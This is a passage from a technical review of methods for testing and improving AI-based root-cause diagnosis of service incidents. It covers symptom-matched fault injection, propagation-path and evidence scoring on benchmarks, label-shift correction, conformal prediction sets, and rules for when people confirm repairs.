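To exhaust the connection pool, the team could run a small program that takes database connections and never returns them. Lowering the pool's size limit would be easier and produce similar symptoms, but the root cause would then be a wrong setting. To create the certificate fault, the team installs an expired certificate on the database. It also closes existing connections, which may otherwise keep working because the service normally checks the certificate only when it opens a new connection.

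A rejected certificate normally produces an error at once, while a full pool makes requests wait. The two faults look alike only if the service keeps retrying the rejected connection until the request times out. The team can then adjust how many connections its program holds until both faults cause a similar share of timeouts. The telemetry still distinguishes the faults, because the gauge reads full in the pool run and the logs contain certificate errors in the other.

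In a hypothetical example, the team attempts 40 pairs. It discards 7 because one fault in the pair hardly affected users and 9 because the timeout rates differed too much, which leaves 24.

| Injected fault | Runs | Diagnosed as pool | Diagnosed as certificate | Other diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full connection pool | 24 | 22 | 1 | 1 |
| Expired certificate | 24 | 19 | 4 | 1 |

The effect of the true cause on the diagnosis is

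P(diagnosis is pool | do(pool)) − P(diagnosis is pool | do(certificate)) = 22/24 − 19/24 = 0.125

A system that is always right scores 1, and one that responds only to the shared symptoms scores 0. The standard error is about 0.10, so 24 pairs are too few to show that the cause had any effect on this system's answer. The overall accuracy of 54% (26 of 48) does not show this. The team can also inject the pool fault in both runs of some pairs to find out how much the answers vary by chance.

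Discarding pairs can bias the result, because the runs that match may be unusual. For instance, if only mild certificate faults resemble pool faults, the test covers only mild certificate faults. The team should report how many pairs it discarded and why.

### When an injection is not a usable incident

A team that injects a fault knows what it did to the system, but not whether the fault caused an incident that anyone could diagnose. In the harder Train Ticket benchmark, 84.4% of the injected faults had no noticeable effect on users. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* explains that retries or automatic scaling can absorb a fault before it causes harm.

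The label can also misdescribe what happened inside the system. In an example from the same paper, a team puts load on a processor, but the system unexpectedly kills the process for running out of memory. The label "processor overload" then doesn't match the behaviour in the telemetry. The benchmark's builders guarded against such mismatches by injecting every fault several times and having engineers check the data. For *LEMMA-RCA* (2024), a dataset with faults such as storage failures and overloaded databases, researchers monitored the metrics and logs during each fault, and several experts reviewed the labels.

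### Labeling the path from cause to symptom

A diagnosis can name the right service for the wrong reason. To detect this, evaluators need to know the *propagation path*, the chain of effects from the root cause to the observed symptoms. *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 500 injected failures with labeled paths.

Someone who labels a path backwards from the symptoms faces the same ambiguity as a diagnosis system, because several causes could explain a timeout. *OpenRCA 2.0* instead starts from the known fault and traces its effects forward to the symptom.

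The team tested 11 frontier language models with three criteria:

| Criterion | Average share of cases |
|---|---|
| Named exactly the right set of root causes | 20.7% |
| Named at least one right root-cause service | 76.0% |
| Named such a service and linked it to the symptom by a verified path | 61.5% |

In 14.5% of cases, the models named a correct service without a supported path. These are about 19% of the cases the models would have passed if graded only on the service.

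The 76.0% is not comparable with a top-1 accuracy, because some failures have more than one root cause and a model that lists several possible causes is more likely to include a correct one. The exact criterion penalises both missing and extra causes, which may explain much of the gap between 76.0% and 20.7%.

*OpenRCA2 v1* (2026), a public snapshot from 2 May, gives an idea of how the cases were chosen, though the paper's final set may differ. Its 500 cases include 314 failures from Train Ticket, 132 from a hotel reservation application and 54 from the OpenTelemetry demonstration shop. In one of the hotel failures, two services were faulty at once. The longest path in a case typically runs through three services, and at most nine.

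The selection excluded failures if the labeling program found no path or found one that contained a loop. These and other filters left 705 candidates. Excluding loops makes the labels cleaner, but loops also occur in real outages, for example when a slow service causes retries that slow it down further.

### Right services, missing links

*Beyond Fault Localization* measured how much of the path agents can reconstruct. Its researchers took 500 incidents from the harder Train Ticket benchmark and worked out each path from the injection record, the telemetry before and during the fault, and the map of which service calls which. After each investigation, the agent named a root cause and listed the affected services and the directed links between them. Two scores compare this list with the true path:

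node F1 = 2 × services in both / (services listed + services in the true path)

edge F1 = 2 × links in both / (links listed + links in the true path)

Suppose an expired certificate in a payment service makes the checkout fail, which breaks the front end. An agent that lists all three services but reverses both causal links gets a node F1 of 1 and an edge F1 of 0.

| Agent and language model | Right root-cause service | Node F1 when right | Edge F1 when right |
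|---|---|---|---|
| mABC, Qwen3.5-Plus | 42.6% | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-Plus | 79.6% | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| ThinkDepth.ai, Qwen3.5-Plus | 79.2% | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| ThinkDepth.ai, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.0% | 0.82 | 0.67 |

Even when the agents named the right service, their paths were incomplete. Replacing Qwen with Sonnet raised ThinkDepth.ai's accuracy by 10.8 percentage points but hardly changed the average quality of its paths when it named the right service. Sonnet may still be better at reconstructing paths, because its average probably includes harder incidents that Qwen got wrong.

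Incidents with a longer path from cause to alarm also help reveal reliance on the symptom, since a system that blames a service close to the alarm will miss a distant cause. With Qwen, ThinkDepth.ai was right in 85.5% of incidents when the cause was two steps from the alarm and 57.1% when it was five steps away. With Sonnet, the figures were 88.2% and 85.7%. Only 21 incidents appear to have had a five-step path, judging from the percentages, so the estimates for that group are rough.

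The researchers also examined ThinkDepth.ai's 154 wrong diagnoses for recurring errors, some of which occurred together. In 42% of the wrong diagnoses with Sonnet and 33% with Qwen, the agent trusted the most prominent anomaly and blamed a service affected by the fault instead of the less conspicuous service that caused it. The agent more often misread the telemetry (86% and 62%), which could lead it to confuse the calling service with the called one. It also often claimed a link between two services without checking the traces (54% and 68%). Prominence therefore explains only part of the failure.

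### Scoring the evidence

*A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* bases part of each agent's score on evidence. Programs first selected candidate evidence for each injected failure. Three engineers then reviewed it independently, and a senior engineer settled their disagreements.

One of its two datasets, AIOps2025, has 400 failures in an online shop. Each label lists the observations that an expert should find, such as high processor use in the affected container. The total score is

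score = 40 × location + 40 × fault type + 10 × evidence + 10 × brevity

Each term runs from 0 to 1, and brevity reaches 1 when the reasoning averages five steps or fewer. An agent could therefore guess every location and fault type correctly, cite none of the expected evidence, and still score 90 out of 100. Judging whether diagnoses rest on evidence requires looking at the evidence term separately. Even that term only checks whether the agent mentioned the right metric, log keyword or service, not whether it interpreted the observation correctly.

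The other dataset, RCA100, has 103 failures in the OpenTelemetry demonstration shop and gives 30 of its 100 points for the causal chain. The agent has to name each step and match numerical conditions there. In one case, errors in the payment service spread to the checkout and then to the operation that places an order. The label requires an error count of at least 882 at every step. These counts confirm that all three were affected, but because the threshold is the same, they don't show where the errors began. The agent needs other evidence for that, such as which service called which.

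Outsiders can't verify the path in every case. For a later experiment, *Beyond Fault Localization* kept only the 57 of the 103 failures where the path had at least one link between services and the released telemetry supported every link. More than 6,000 teams entered the competitions that used the two datasets, but the benchmark paper doesn't report their scores, so it is unclear how many right answers lacked evidence.

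### Data pipelines and helpful error messages

*DataTrace* injects faults into data pipelines, where programs turn raw records into tables and reports. In its main example, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of the correct $127 million because the injected fault makes an upstream table supply the previous day's exchange rates. Nothing crashes and no error appears, so the agent has to trace the figure back through the revenue and payment tables.

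The agent uses tools that record every object it opens. A right answer counts as unsupported if the agent opened fewer than half of the objects on the accepted path. In the exchange rate example, the path has three objects, so if the agent names the right table after opening only one of them, its answer counts as unsupported.

Seven commercial models each attempted 64 tasks twice. The tasks covered 13 of the benchmark's 83 environments and nine of its 21 kinds of fault. On average, the models found the right cause in 48% of runs, and 18% of the average model's right answers were unsupported. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found the right cause in 68.8% of runs and gave an answer that was both right and supported in 58.6% of runs.

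All the unsupported answers came from failures with an explicit error, where they made up 75 of the 326 right answers (23%). None of the 105 right answers were unsupported in cases like the revenue example, where a value was wrong but no error appeared.

This is probably because an error message can reveal the cause. When the fault was a renamed column, the message exposed the column, and in a pilot GPT-5 always named the right cause, though in 92% of these cases it had opened less than half of the path. Hiding the logs barely changed accuracy as long as the symptom description stayed precise. When the researchers also made the description generic, both accuracy and lucky guesses fell.

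This is direct evidence that the agents were using the wording of the symptom. The wording happened to be a good clue in these tasks because the message pointed to the real cause. If two different faults produced the same message, an agent that relied on the wording would misdiagnose at least one of them. *DataTrace* would need matched faults of that kind to measure the resulting errors.

### Paths written after the answer

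A correct path doesn't prove that the agent used it to reach the diagnosis. The agent may have guessed the answer from the symptom and then written a plausible path to it. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, agents reported their paths only at the end, and no rule required them to check each link with a query.

*DataTrace* instead uses the record of objects an agent opened, which the agent can't invent afterwards. But an agent can open a table without using its contents, and the paper acknowledges that its score measures only coverage. The researchers tested whether hiding evidence changes an agent's answer, but only in a small pilot.

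The score can also be too strict, because the agent may follow a valid route that the label doesn't include. In 7 of the 64 tasks, an agent that took a single shortest route from symptom to cause could score below the threshold for a supported answer.

Evaluators can test an agent without interpreting its explanation by injecting two faults with matching symptoms in separate runs. A fixed guess based on those symptoms can't be right for both faults, however convincing the explanation. To learn when the agent settled on its answer, evaluators can also have it record its leading hypothesis after every query. If it names one cause before seeing any evidence that distinguishes the two faults, and never considers another, it probably produced the explanation after the guess.

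### Causal tests and causal discovery

Injected faults can test a diagnosis system whether or not it uses causal methods. The test compares only inputs and answers, so it works for a language model or a simple classifier. Some diagnosis systems are built on *causal discovery*, which tries to infer from telemetry which measurements influence which others. They then follow the inferred links back from the symptom to a cause.

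*Root Cause Analysis of Failures from Partial Causal Structures* (2025) divides existing causal methods into two groups. Some trace changes back through a known causal structure. Others ignore the structure and test which relationships between measurements changed after the failure. The paper assumes a single root cause, which would not hold for the hotel failure with two faulty services.

In *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems*, Pham evaluated 21 root cause analysis methods on eight datasets, both synthetic and from running microservices. As noted earlier, many methods in a previous evaluation of the same size struggled to do better than picking a service at random. Chance performance is easy to misjudge because it depends on the number of services and the measure. Pham's thesis often uses Avg@5, which averages the share of incidents with the true cause among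 the first one, two, three, four and five guesses. With *n* services in random order,

Avg@5 = (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) / (5n) = 3/n

Random guessing would score 25% on a system with 12 services and about 5% on one with 64, so a score of 30% would be barely better than chance on the small system but well above it on the large one.

Causal methods depend on assumptions that operations data often violate. According to Pham, most assume that an earlier step has detected the anomaly correctly. If detection is late, the period treated as normal includes data from the failure. Many methods also need a map of service calls, and some detection rules assume that normal metrics follow a bell curve.

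Inferring causes from observations is also difficult in itself. If heavy traffic raises both processor use and latency but the data don't include traffic, a method may infer that one causes the other. Metrics recorded once a minute can't show the order of effects that spread within seconds. *Beyond Fault Localization* notes that even a correct graph describes statistical dependencies between services, not the route a fault took in one incident.

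If a method scores poorly, injecting faults lets evaluators test its assumptions separately to find out which one failed. They can give the method the exact injection time instead of the detected time and see whether accuracy improves. In further runs, they can hold traffic constant, record metrics more often, or add a missing metric.

### How injected faults differ from real ones

Injected faults tend to be simpler than real ones. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* describes them as relatively clean, with a single cause and controlled settings, while production failures may have several causes, come and go, or build up over a long time. Its test applications have around a dozen services, compared with hundreds or thousands in production. Tests with injected faults can therefore show that a system confuses two faults, but a system that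 passes them may still fail on a messier incident.

The mix of faults also differs, because the team decides how often to inject each one. Separate accuracy figures for each cause solve part of this problem:

expected accuracy = Σ_c (share of cause c in real incidents) × (accuracy on cause c)

In the invented test, the system was right in 22 of 24 runs with injected pool faults (92%) and 4 of 24 runs with injected certificate faults (17%). Of the 189 timeout incidents in the old record, 171 were pool faults, so the system's expected accuracy on those incidents is about 85%. After the mix reverses to 19 pool faults and 162 certificate faults, expected accuracy falls to about 25%. The calculation assumes that injected faults are as easy to diagnose as real ones with the same cause, and it can't account for causes that nobody injected.

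*DataTrace* offers limited evidence that results on injected faults carry over to naturally occurring ones. Three models ranked in the same order on both, although the types of fault differed. With three models, the orders would match by chance one time in six.

Some causes are too dangerous or too slow to inject in a live service, such as the destruction of customer data or a memory leak that takes months to cause trouble. A team can inject data loss in an isolated copy and speed up a leak, though a faster leak may leave different evidence. The failure of an outside provider is harder to reproduce. Blocking traffic to the provider causes similar symptoms, but the root cause is then the team's own network rule, and a system that identifies the rule has made the correct diagnosis.

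For some real faults, a team can remove the cause instead of injecting it. *DataTrace* also collects cases from the repair histories of public software projects. It keeps a case only if the version before the repair reproduces the symptom and the repaired version does not. This directly checks that removing a naturally occurring fault prevents the failure. The method works when the faulty version still exists and can run again, which is common for errors in code but rare for a failed network link or a sudden surge of customers.

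## Reducing the reliance in training and in use

A team that finds its system relying on surface features can change how it trains the model, or change what the system does between receiving an incident and acting on a diagnosis. Changing the training suits classifiers and models that the team can fine-tune. Teams that rent a language model usually can't retrain it, so they depend on changing how the system uses it.

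### Changing what the model learns from

The simplest remedy in training is to remove features that act as shortcuts, such as server names and timestamps. The team has to know which features these are, and other features may carry the same information, as port numbers apparently did in Roy and Minu's traffic data. Removal can also delete real evidence, such as the buffer sizes that VulDeePecker needed. It also does not correct outdated fault rates. In the pool and certificate example, a model without the timeouts would still give the pool a probability of 0.900, its share of the old record.

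Adding symptom-matched cases makes the shortcut useless without removing the feature. The old record has 171 pool incidents and 18 certificate incidents with timeouts. If the team injects another 153 certificate faults that cause timeouts, there are 171 of each. Always naming the pool is then right half the time, while following the pool gauge is right in 92.5% of cases, although the two rules were equally accurate on the original record. To use this remedy, the team must know which causes share symptoms and be able to find or inject cases of the rarer cause.

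Reweighting by group, meaning each combination of symptom and cause, achieves a similar balance without new incidents. It requires the team to know the symptom and cause of every training incident. Counting each of the 18 certificate incidents 9.5 times gives both groups equal influence. But the training set still contains only 18 certificate incidents, and a wrong label on one of them also counts 9.5 times.

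Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) adjusts the weights during training. It looks for the model whose worst group has the lowest loss:

min_θ max_g (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓ(f_θ(s_i), c_i)

θ is the model's parameters, n_g is the number of incidents in group *g*, f_θ(s_i) is the model's output for the symptoms of incident *i*, c_i is the true cause, and ℓ is the loss. With only the timeouts, the best solution gives each cause a probability of 0.5, for a log loss of 0.69 in both groups. Using the gauge can lower the worst group's loss to 0.26, so training strongly favours using it. The method can fail if a large network memorises every training incident, because the loss is then near zero in all groups. A single odd case can also make a group of two or three incidents dominate training.

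Retraining the last layer requires group labels for only a small set of incidents. The team trains a network normally, then freezes everything except the final layer, which combines the network's internal features into scores, and refits that layer on a balanced set. This works only if the frozen features contain the evidence needed to tell incidents apart. In the setting that LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed, where a shortcut kept the network from learning the true rule at all, the frozen features would contain little of that evidence.

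Invariant learning requires incidents from several environments, such as different services or months. It favors features whose relationship to the cause is the same in all of them. Label shift changes that relationship even for good evidence. When the gauge is full and requests time out, the probability of a pool fault is 0.994 in the old period and 0.679 in the new one, so a strict invariant learner would reject the gauge along with the timeouts. If the team first gives both causes equal weight in each period, the probability is 0.947 in both, and the learner keeps the gauge.

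Outside operations, the 2025 and 2026 comparisons described earlier had mixed results. Removing contextual fields helped Roy and Minu's intrusion detectors, but paired examples helped CodeBERT only a little in *PatchCon*, and the effect of changing a network's activation functions faded with longer training.

The closest evidence on service incidents is about prompts rather than training. RCACopilot and some of the models that Riddell and colleagues tested did better when the prompt left out certain alert information. There appears to be no published test of group reweighting, group DRO, last-layer retraining or invariant learning on service incidents, so a team that tries them has to measure the benefit itself.

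### Correcting for a new mix of causes

Balanced training produces probabilities for an artificial record in which each cause is equally common. A model trained on the old record has a similar problem, because its probabilities describe a mix of causes that no longer exists. One correction handles both cases:

p'(c | s) ∝ p(c | s) · p'(c) / p(c)

The model outputs p(c | s), the probability of cause *c* given symptoms *s*. The share of cause *c* in the training data is p(c), and its current share is p'(c). By Bayes' rule, dividing the output by p(c) leaves a number proportional to p(s | c), the probability of the symptoms under that cause. Multiplying this number by p'(c), then scaling the results for all causes to add up to 1, adjusts the output to the current shares.

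For the timeouts-only model, the calculation is:

| Cause | Old output | Current share / old share | Product | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection pool | 0.905 | 0.10 / 0.90 | 0.101 | 0.105 |
| Certificate | 0.095 | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.857 | 0.895 |

The result, 0.105, is the true probability after the mix reverses. The calculation requires no retraining, and it also corrects the gauge model's probability when the gauge is not full, from 0.5 to the true value of 0.012.

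The team still needs the current shares, which it can estimate from the gauge readings or from confirmed causes. The estimate can be rough. If the true share of pool faults is one in ten but they made up three of the last ten confirmed causes, the corrected probability of the pool is 0.31, and the model still ranks the certificate first. But if none of the ten was a pool fault, the formula sets the pool's probability to zero whatever the gauge reading. Adding one to each count before calculating the shares avoids this.

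The correction assumes that each cause still produces its old symptoms. If a new release changes them, the corrected figure is wrong too.

The correction can't be applied to a cause that never occurred in the training data, because p(c) is zero and the classifier has no output for that cause. If the team learns that broken network links, which were absent from the training data, now cause 30% of incidents, it still doesn't know how often a broken link produces timeouts, and the formula can't be used to calculate it.

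### Looking for evidence that separates the causes

A system in use can also keep several possible causes open and look for an observation that separates them. Suppose that some connections are busy in 90% of pool incidents and 80% of certificate incidents. Finding busy connections raises the probability that the pool is the cause only from 0.905 to 0.914, although it may look like confirmation. If the certificate's expiry date has passed in all certificate incidents and 1% of pool incidents, finding an expired certificate lowers that probability from 0.905 to 0.09.

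An agent can apply this reasoning without exact numbers by writing down, before it runs a query, what it expects to find if each possible cause were the real one. Doing this greatly improved the models' diagnoses in Gogleva and colleagues' tests.

*Diviner* describes how Meta's incident agent of the same name builds this approach into its memory. The agent condenses each reviewed incident into a short record of its context, symptoms, cause, distinguishing evidence and repair. It keeps separate search indexes for the context, symptoms, cause and repair. A search by symptom can therefore return incidents with different causes, and each record includes the evidence that distinguished its cause from other possible causes.

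A past incident can suggest a hypothesis or a test, but only evidence from the current incident can support a conclusion. The agent marks each hypothesis as supported, refuted or unresolved and links it to specific observations. The software also distinguishes a valid query that returned nothing from one that failed. An empty result may count against a hypothesis, but only for the target and time range the query covered. A timeout or a denied request is not evidence for or against a hypothesis. Before the agent reports a cause, a second agent checks the cited evidence and sends unsupported claims back as questions.

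Across the investigations that Meta could score, Diviner found the exact cause in 45% and pointed responders in a useful direction in 60%. Its lowest score was 25%, on incidents caused by product experiments. The paper attributes this to missing data about which users were in which experiment and when.

The most informative test ran Claude on the same past incidents with and without the Diviner software. The software raised the score for finding the exact cause by 11 percentage points, to 30% (95% confidence interval for the gain: 3 to 20 points), and cut the average time by 52%. The score for how well evidence supported the claims did not clearly change. Diviner combines expert procedures, retrieval, planning and evidence checks, so the test does not isolate the effect of how it handles past incidents.

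Meta also reports that teams using Diviner with procedures written by their own experts mitigated incidents about 52% faster, while teams without such procedures improved by only 0–10%. The comparisons are observational, and the incidents or staffing may have differed, but the gap suggests that local knowledge mattered.

### When to abstain

If no available observation separates the causes, the system should say so and hand over what it has. Diviner does this with a partial assessment that may rule out one cause or recommend the next test. A classifier needs a threshold instead. If handing an incident to a person costs *a* and acting on a wrong diagnosis costs *w*, acting is worthwhile only when

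p > 1 − a / w

where *p* is the probability that the diagnosis is right. If a wrong action costs ten times as much as a handover, the threshold is 0.9.

The timeouts-only model passes this threshold with its 0.905, so after the mix reverses it acts on all 181 incidents with timeouts and is wrong in 162. The model with the gauge is wrong only about 8 times, even without the label-shift correction, because it acts only when the gauge is full and abstains in the other 156 incidents. Its abstention rate rises from 18% in the old period to 86% in the new one. A rise that large is a useful alarm because the team can see it before anyone confirms a cause.

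A *conformal set* replaces the single diagnosis with a list of causes that should include the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The team builds it from *n* held-out incidents with confirmed causes:

1. For each held-out incident, calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true cause.
2. Sort these scores and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the limit *q*, where α is the accepted error rate and the brackets mean rounding up.
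3. For a new incident, list every cause *c* for which 1 − p(c | s) is at most *q*.

The list then includes the true cause with probability at least 1 − α, even if the model is poor. The guarantee requires that the held-out and new incidents come from the same distribution.

Suppose 189 held-out incidents with timeouts have the old mix, and α is 10%. The limit is the 171st-lowest score, 0.095, so the timeouts-only model lists only the pool. The list includes the true cause in 90.5% of old incidents, which meets the 90% guarantee, but in only 10.5% of new ones. Even in the old period, it misses every certificate fault, because the guarantee holds on average across incidents, not for each cause. With α at 5%, the limit rises to 0.905 and the model lists both causes. That list includes the true cause in both periods, and an engineer who sees two causes knows to check further.

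Setting a separate limit for each cause fixes the problem with averages because the guarantee then holds within each cause. It therefore also holds under label shift. At a 10% error rate, however, this method needs at least nine confirmed incidents of a cause before it can leave that cause off the list. Many categories in the email service's record had very few incidents, so the lists could become too long to be useful.

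Neither kind of set can include a cause that is missing from the model's list. An empty set would suggest a new cause, but the model doesn't produce one when a new cause has familiar symptoms, because it receives its usual input and lists the usual causes. About a quarter of the email incidents had a cause from a new category, so sets that covered 90% of the others would include the true cause in only about 68% of all the email incidents.

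### Rules that check an agent's work

*Beyond Fault Localization* introduced DiagGuard in August 2026, which adds checks to an existing agent without changing its model. The researchers derived the checks from errors that agents had made in failed investigations, such as skipping the comparison with a healthy period, claiming a link between services without testing it, or reading missing data as a sign of health.

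The first part, the Grounder, gives the agent a profile of what the telemetry contains before the agent writes a query, so that it doesn't overlook a whole type of evidence. The Verifier prompts the agent to audit its approach before the investigation starts, and to reconcile its answer with the collected evidence before it commits to a cause. None of these instructions reveals the answer, and the researchers kept the rules the same in every test.

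DiagGuard raised top-1 accuracy in all fourteen configurations of agent, language model and dataset. On the 400 incidents of AIOps2025, the agent ThinkDepth.ai gained 6.5 points with Qwen and 9.0 with Doubao, a model from ByteDance. The other twelve configurations paired each of six agents with the same two models on 57 incidents from RCA100. Their gains ranged from 3.5 to 35.1 points, with a median of 10.5.

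With 57 incidents, a gain of 10.5 points means six more correct diagnoses, and 3.5 points means two. Any one of these gains could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain gains in all twelve configurations, even though they share the same incidents. The largest gain came from an agent that had diagnosed only two of the 57 incidents without DiagGuard.

The researchers measured each part separately on AIOps2025 with Doubao, running every version five times:

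| Version | Top-1 accuracy | Tokens per incident |
|---|---|---|
| No additions | 43.5% | 177,000 |
| Verifier only | 47.6% | 344,000 |
| Grounder only | 48.0% | 212,000 |
| Both | 52.5% | 319,000 |

The gains add up almost exactly, so the parts seem to prevent different errors. Extra computation alone doesn't explain the improvement, because the version that used the most tokens gained the least.

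With DiagGuard, the share of RCA100 runs in which the agent claimed a link without testing it fell from 57.3% to 44.7%, and the share in which it gave up on a source after an error or an empty result fell from 15.1% to 4.7%. Misreading the telemetry did not become less common (11.8% before, 13.6% after). DiagGuard therefore helped agents collect evidence more than it helped them interpret it. Nobody has tested it on symptom-matched pairs, a test that would show whether it reduces reliance on surface features.

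### Extracting the evidence before the model reasons

*EviRCA* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) searches for anomalies with ordinary code instead of the language model. The code reads the metrics, logs and traces and writes a set of evidence cards. Each card describes one abnormal type of resource on one component, with the time the anomaly began, the measurements that show it and the possible reasons for it.

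The code picks a detection method to suit each metric. A metric that normally stays near zero must exceed a minimum size as well as a relative threshold, so that a jump from zero to a tiny value doesn't count. A metric that always sits near its maximum can't cross an upper threshold, so the code flags it for a check against other evidence. The code also looks for faults that show up only in other components. If several programs on one machine slow down together, it adds a card for the machine.

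The language model then compares the cards. It can use eight fixed tools to request a metric's history, the map of service calls or sample log lines, but it can't run code or read the raw files. In tests on OpenRCA with each of two language models, EviRCA answered every part of the question correctly in 40.6–43.9% of incidents, compared with at most 15.2% for earlier methods using the same models. It also used 15 to 26 times fewer tokens.

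According to Wang and colleagues, the main remaining difficulty is judging evidence that the code has already found. Gopal and Krishnan similarly found that most wrong answers on OpenRCA's Market data came from reasoning gaps. A fixed extraction stage still limits the model, which can't consider an anomaly that the code and tools never show it. The method also compares each metric with its behaviour over the full day, including hours after the incident for which a live system would not yet have data. Engineers must also describe each new system's structure in a configuration file before the method can run on it.

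### A vendor's test of a causal model

Causely, a company that sells a causal model of customers' systems, gives agents precomputed conclusions as well as evidence. Its software keeps a map of services and a library of faults with their usual symptoms, and ranks root causes by

P(r | S⁺) ∝ P(r) · Π P(s | r), over the active symptoms *s*

where *r* is a root cause and S⁺ is the set of active symptoms. In this published form, only symptoms that are present count. A connection pool that is not full would therefore not lower the probability of a pool fault, although that is the evidence that separates it from a certificate fault.

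In Causely's own study of its product, Dalal, Sara and colleagues (2026) tested four agent configurations with and without the product in 72 runs. When a payment service had an injected fault, the product cut the average time to a diagnosis by 63% and token use by 60%. The study's headline result is that accuracy on root-cause questions rose from 75% to 100%, or from 9 to 12 correct answers out of 12, but this pools runs with the fault and runs on a healthy system.

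The runs on the healthy system test whether an agent can conclude that nothing is wrong. Without the product, two of the four configurations each reported a nonexistent incident in two of three runs. In one of these runs, Codex attributed the supposed incident to a restart that had happened 74 minutes earlier. With the product, there was only one false alarm. These results are promising, but the study reports no significance tests and used only one fault, with no other that had similar symptoms, so it can't show whether the causal model reduces reliance on surface similarity.

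### Which structure helps

All these systems add structure around a language model, but structure can also hinder diagnosis. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) compared five published diagnosis agents with three much simpler programs. The first program sends the model one package of evidence and asks for an answer. The second lets the model write its own database queries, and the third is Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, with access to the incident's files.

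The team screened 542 incidents from eight public datasets and drew 90 from those that passed. It excluded incidents for problems such as contradictory labels or no visible evidence of the fault.

| Type of method | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simple programs | 65–77% |
| Published agents | 16–53% |
| Methods without a language model | 6–39% |
| Random choice | 5.5% |

The figures in the ranges for language models are averages across up to three mid-tier models. Every simple program beat every published agent on each model tested with both, although one lead was too small to be significant. *Beyond Fault Localization* found the same pattern on its benchmark, where four general-purpose agents scored 65–80% and five specialised agents using the same model scored 43–53%.

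One incident shows how a fixed procedure can lead to the most visible symptom instead of the cause. A configuration fault stopped the shopping cart service from reaching the inventory service. The cart produced many errors, while inventory produced none and stopped receiving requests. An agent called FoA matched the incident to a procedure that never reads logs, and identified the cart as the cause. mABC followed the failing calls from the website and also stopped at the cart. Two statistical methods looked only for rising metrics, so they ranked inventory's falling request count near the bottom. The agent that wrote its own queries found 1,291 log lines about refused connections to inventory, checked inventory's request count, and correctly identified inventory as the cause.

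A weakness of the comparison is that the alerts omit the type of fault, which may have hurt FoA in particular. In FoA's original paper, the alert states the type, which determines the procedure. Bi and colleagues withheld it because it would give away part of the answer. They also measured the share of model calls that each agent's program makes at fixed points. The share is zero for the simple programs and at least 10% for the published agents, but among the published agents a higher share did not mean lower accuracy. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that only an experiment that removes the fixed steps from one agent could show that those steps cause the errors.

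The studies suggest that structure helps when it gives the model information or prompts it to check something, and does harm when it restricts what the model can see. DiagGuard adds questions without restricting the investigation. Diviner starts from an expert's procedure, but the agent can add or drop steps as it finds evidence. FoA's procedure lacked a log search, and its model could not add one.

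Evidence packages fall in between. The single-call program in the October study also used rules to select its evidence. It scored 65%, better than any published agent, but with GPT-6 Luna it failed on 26% of incidents in all three attempts, compared with 14–16% for the two programs that could run their own searches. Preselected evidence therefore seems to be a good starting point if the model can also go back to the raw data. The October study excluded EviRCA because it is configured separately for each system, so nobody has compared it with these simple programs on the same incidents.

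The benefit of added structure also depends on the agent. ThinkDepth.ai, which already investigates freely, gained only 3.5 and 7.0 points from DiagGuard on RCA100, while the tightly scripted mABC gained 21.1 and 35.1. A team should therefore compare any specialised system with a simple agent that uses the same model and data, and should repeat the runs, because Codex with GPT-6 Luna scored from 62% to 76% on the same 90 incidents.

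### From a diagnosis to a repair

A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a correct repair. Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, tested the step from diagnosis to repair on 302 injected incidents in the Online Boutique application. For each incident, they listed the valid combinations of repair and target. The best language models with retrieval identified the right service in 91.4–99.7% of incidents but chose a valid repair in only 36.8–60.3%.

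Even when a method correctly identified both the service and the type of fault, it chose an invalid repair 39.5–62.0% of the time. For example, a method might restart a service when the fault lies in name resolution, or when the team needs to roll back a traffic rule. When Qi and colleagues replayed one Qwen-based system's choices on live incidents, 146 of the 302 choices (48%) were both valid and successful.

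Test results can determine what a system may do on its own. The rules below are inferences from the tests described so far, not an established standard:

| Test result | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Same diagnosis for both incidents in a matched pair | No automatic repair for either cause |
| Old names for new causes, with high confidence | A person confirms each diagnosis, whatever its confidence |
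| Right service, but no evidence for the path | A person checks the evidence before any repair |
| Right diagnosis, but an invalid repair | The system diagnoses and a person chooses the repair |
| Lower accuracy on recent incidents | Automatic repair stops until the system passes again |

The team should apply these rules to each cause separately, since a system's high accuracy on pool faults doesn't show that its certificate diagnoses are reliable. The team also needs enough tests. If a system makes no mistakes in 24 independent tests, the team can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 12%. Showing that the rate is below 5% with the same confidence takes 59 tests in a row without a mistake.

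A person should also confirm a repair if it could destroy data, if it is hard to undo, or if the remaining possible causes require different repairs. If they all require the same harmless step, such as sending traffic to a healthy region, the system can take it before anyone knows the cause. Diviner, by contrast, leaves every repair to people.

After a repair, the team still has to find out whether the diagnosis was right. A restart is especially uninformative because it closes leaked connections, frees memory and reloads configuration files all at once. In the running example, a restart would restore a service whose connection pool was full. It would also restore one with an expired certificate if a new certificate was already installed but not yet loaded. Recovery therefore does little to show which cause was present. Agents in *SREGym* often repaired failures they had misdiagnosed, and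 a restart is one way this can happen.

A better check looks for a result that would be expected under only one of the possible causes. If a leak filled the pool, the number of open connections should start to climb again after the restart. If the certificate was at fault, a copy of the service should fail with the old certificate and work with the new one. Until such a check succeeds, the team should record the incident as mitigated with an unconfirmed cause and keep it out of the training data and the store of past incidents. Otherwise, when the same symptoms next occur, the system may retrieve a wrong diagnosis that appears to have worked.
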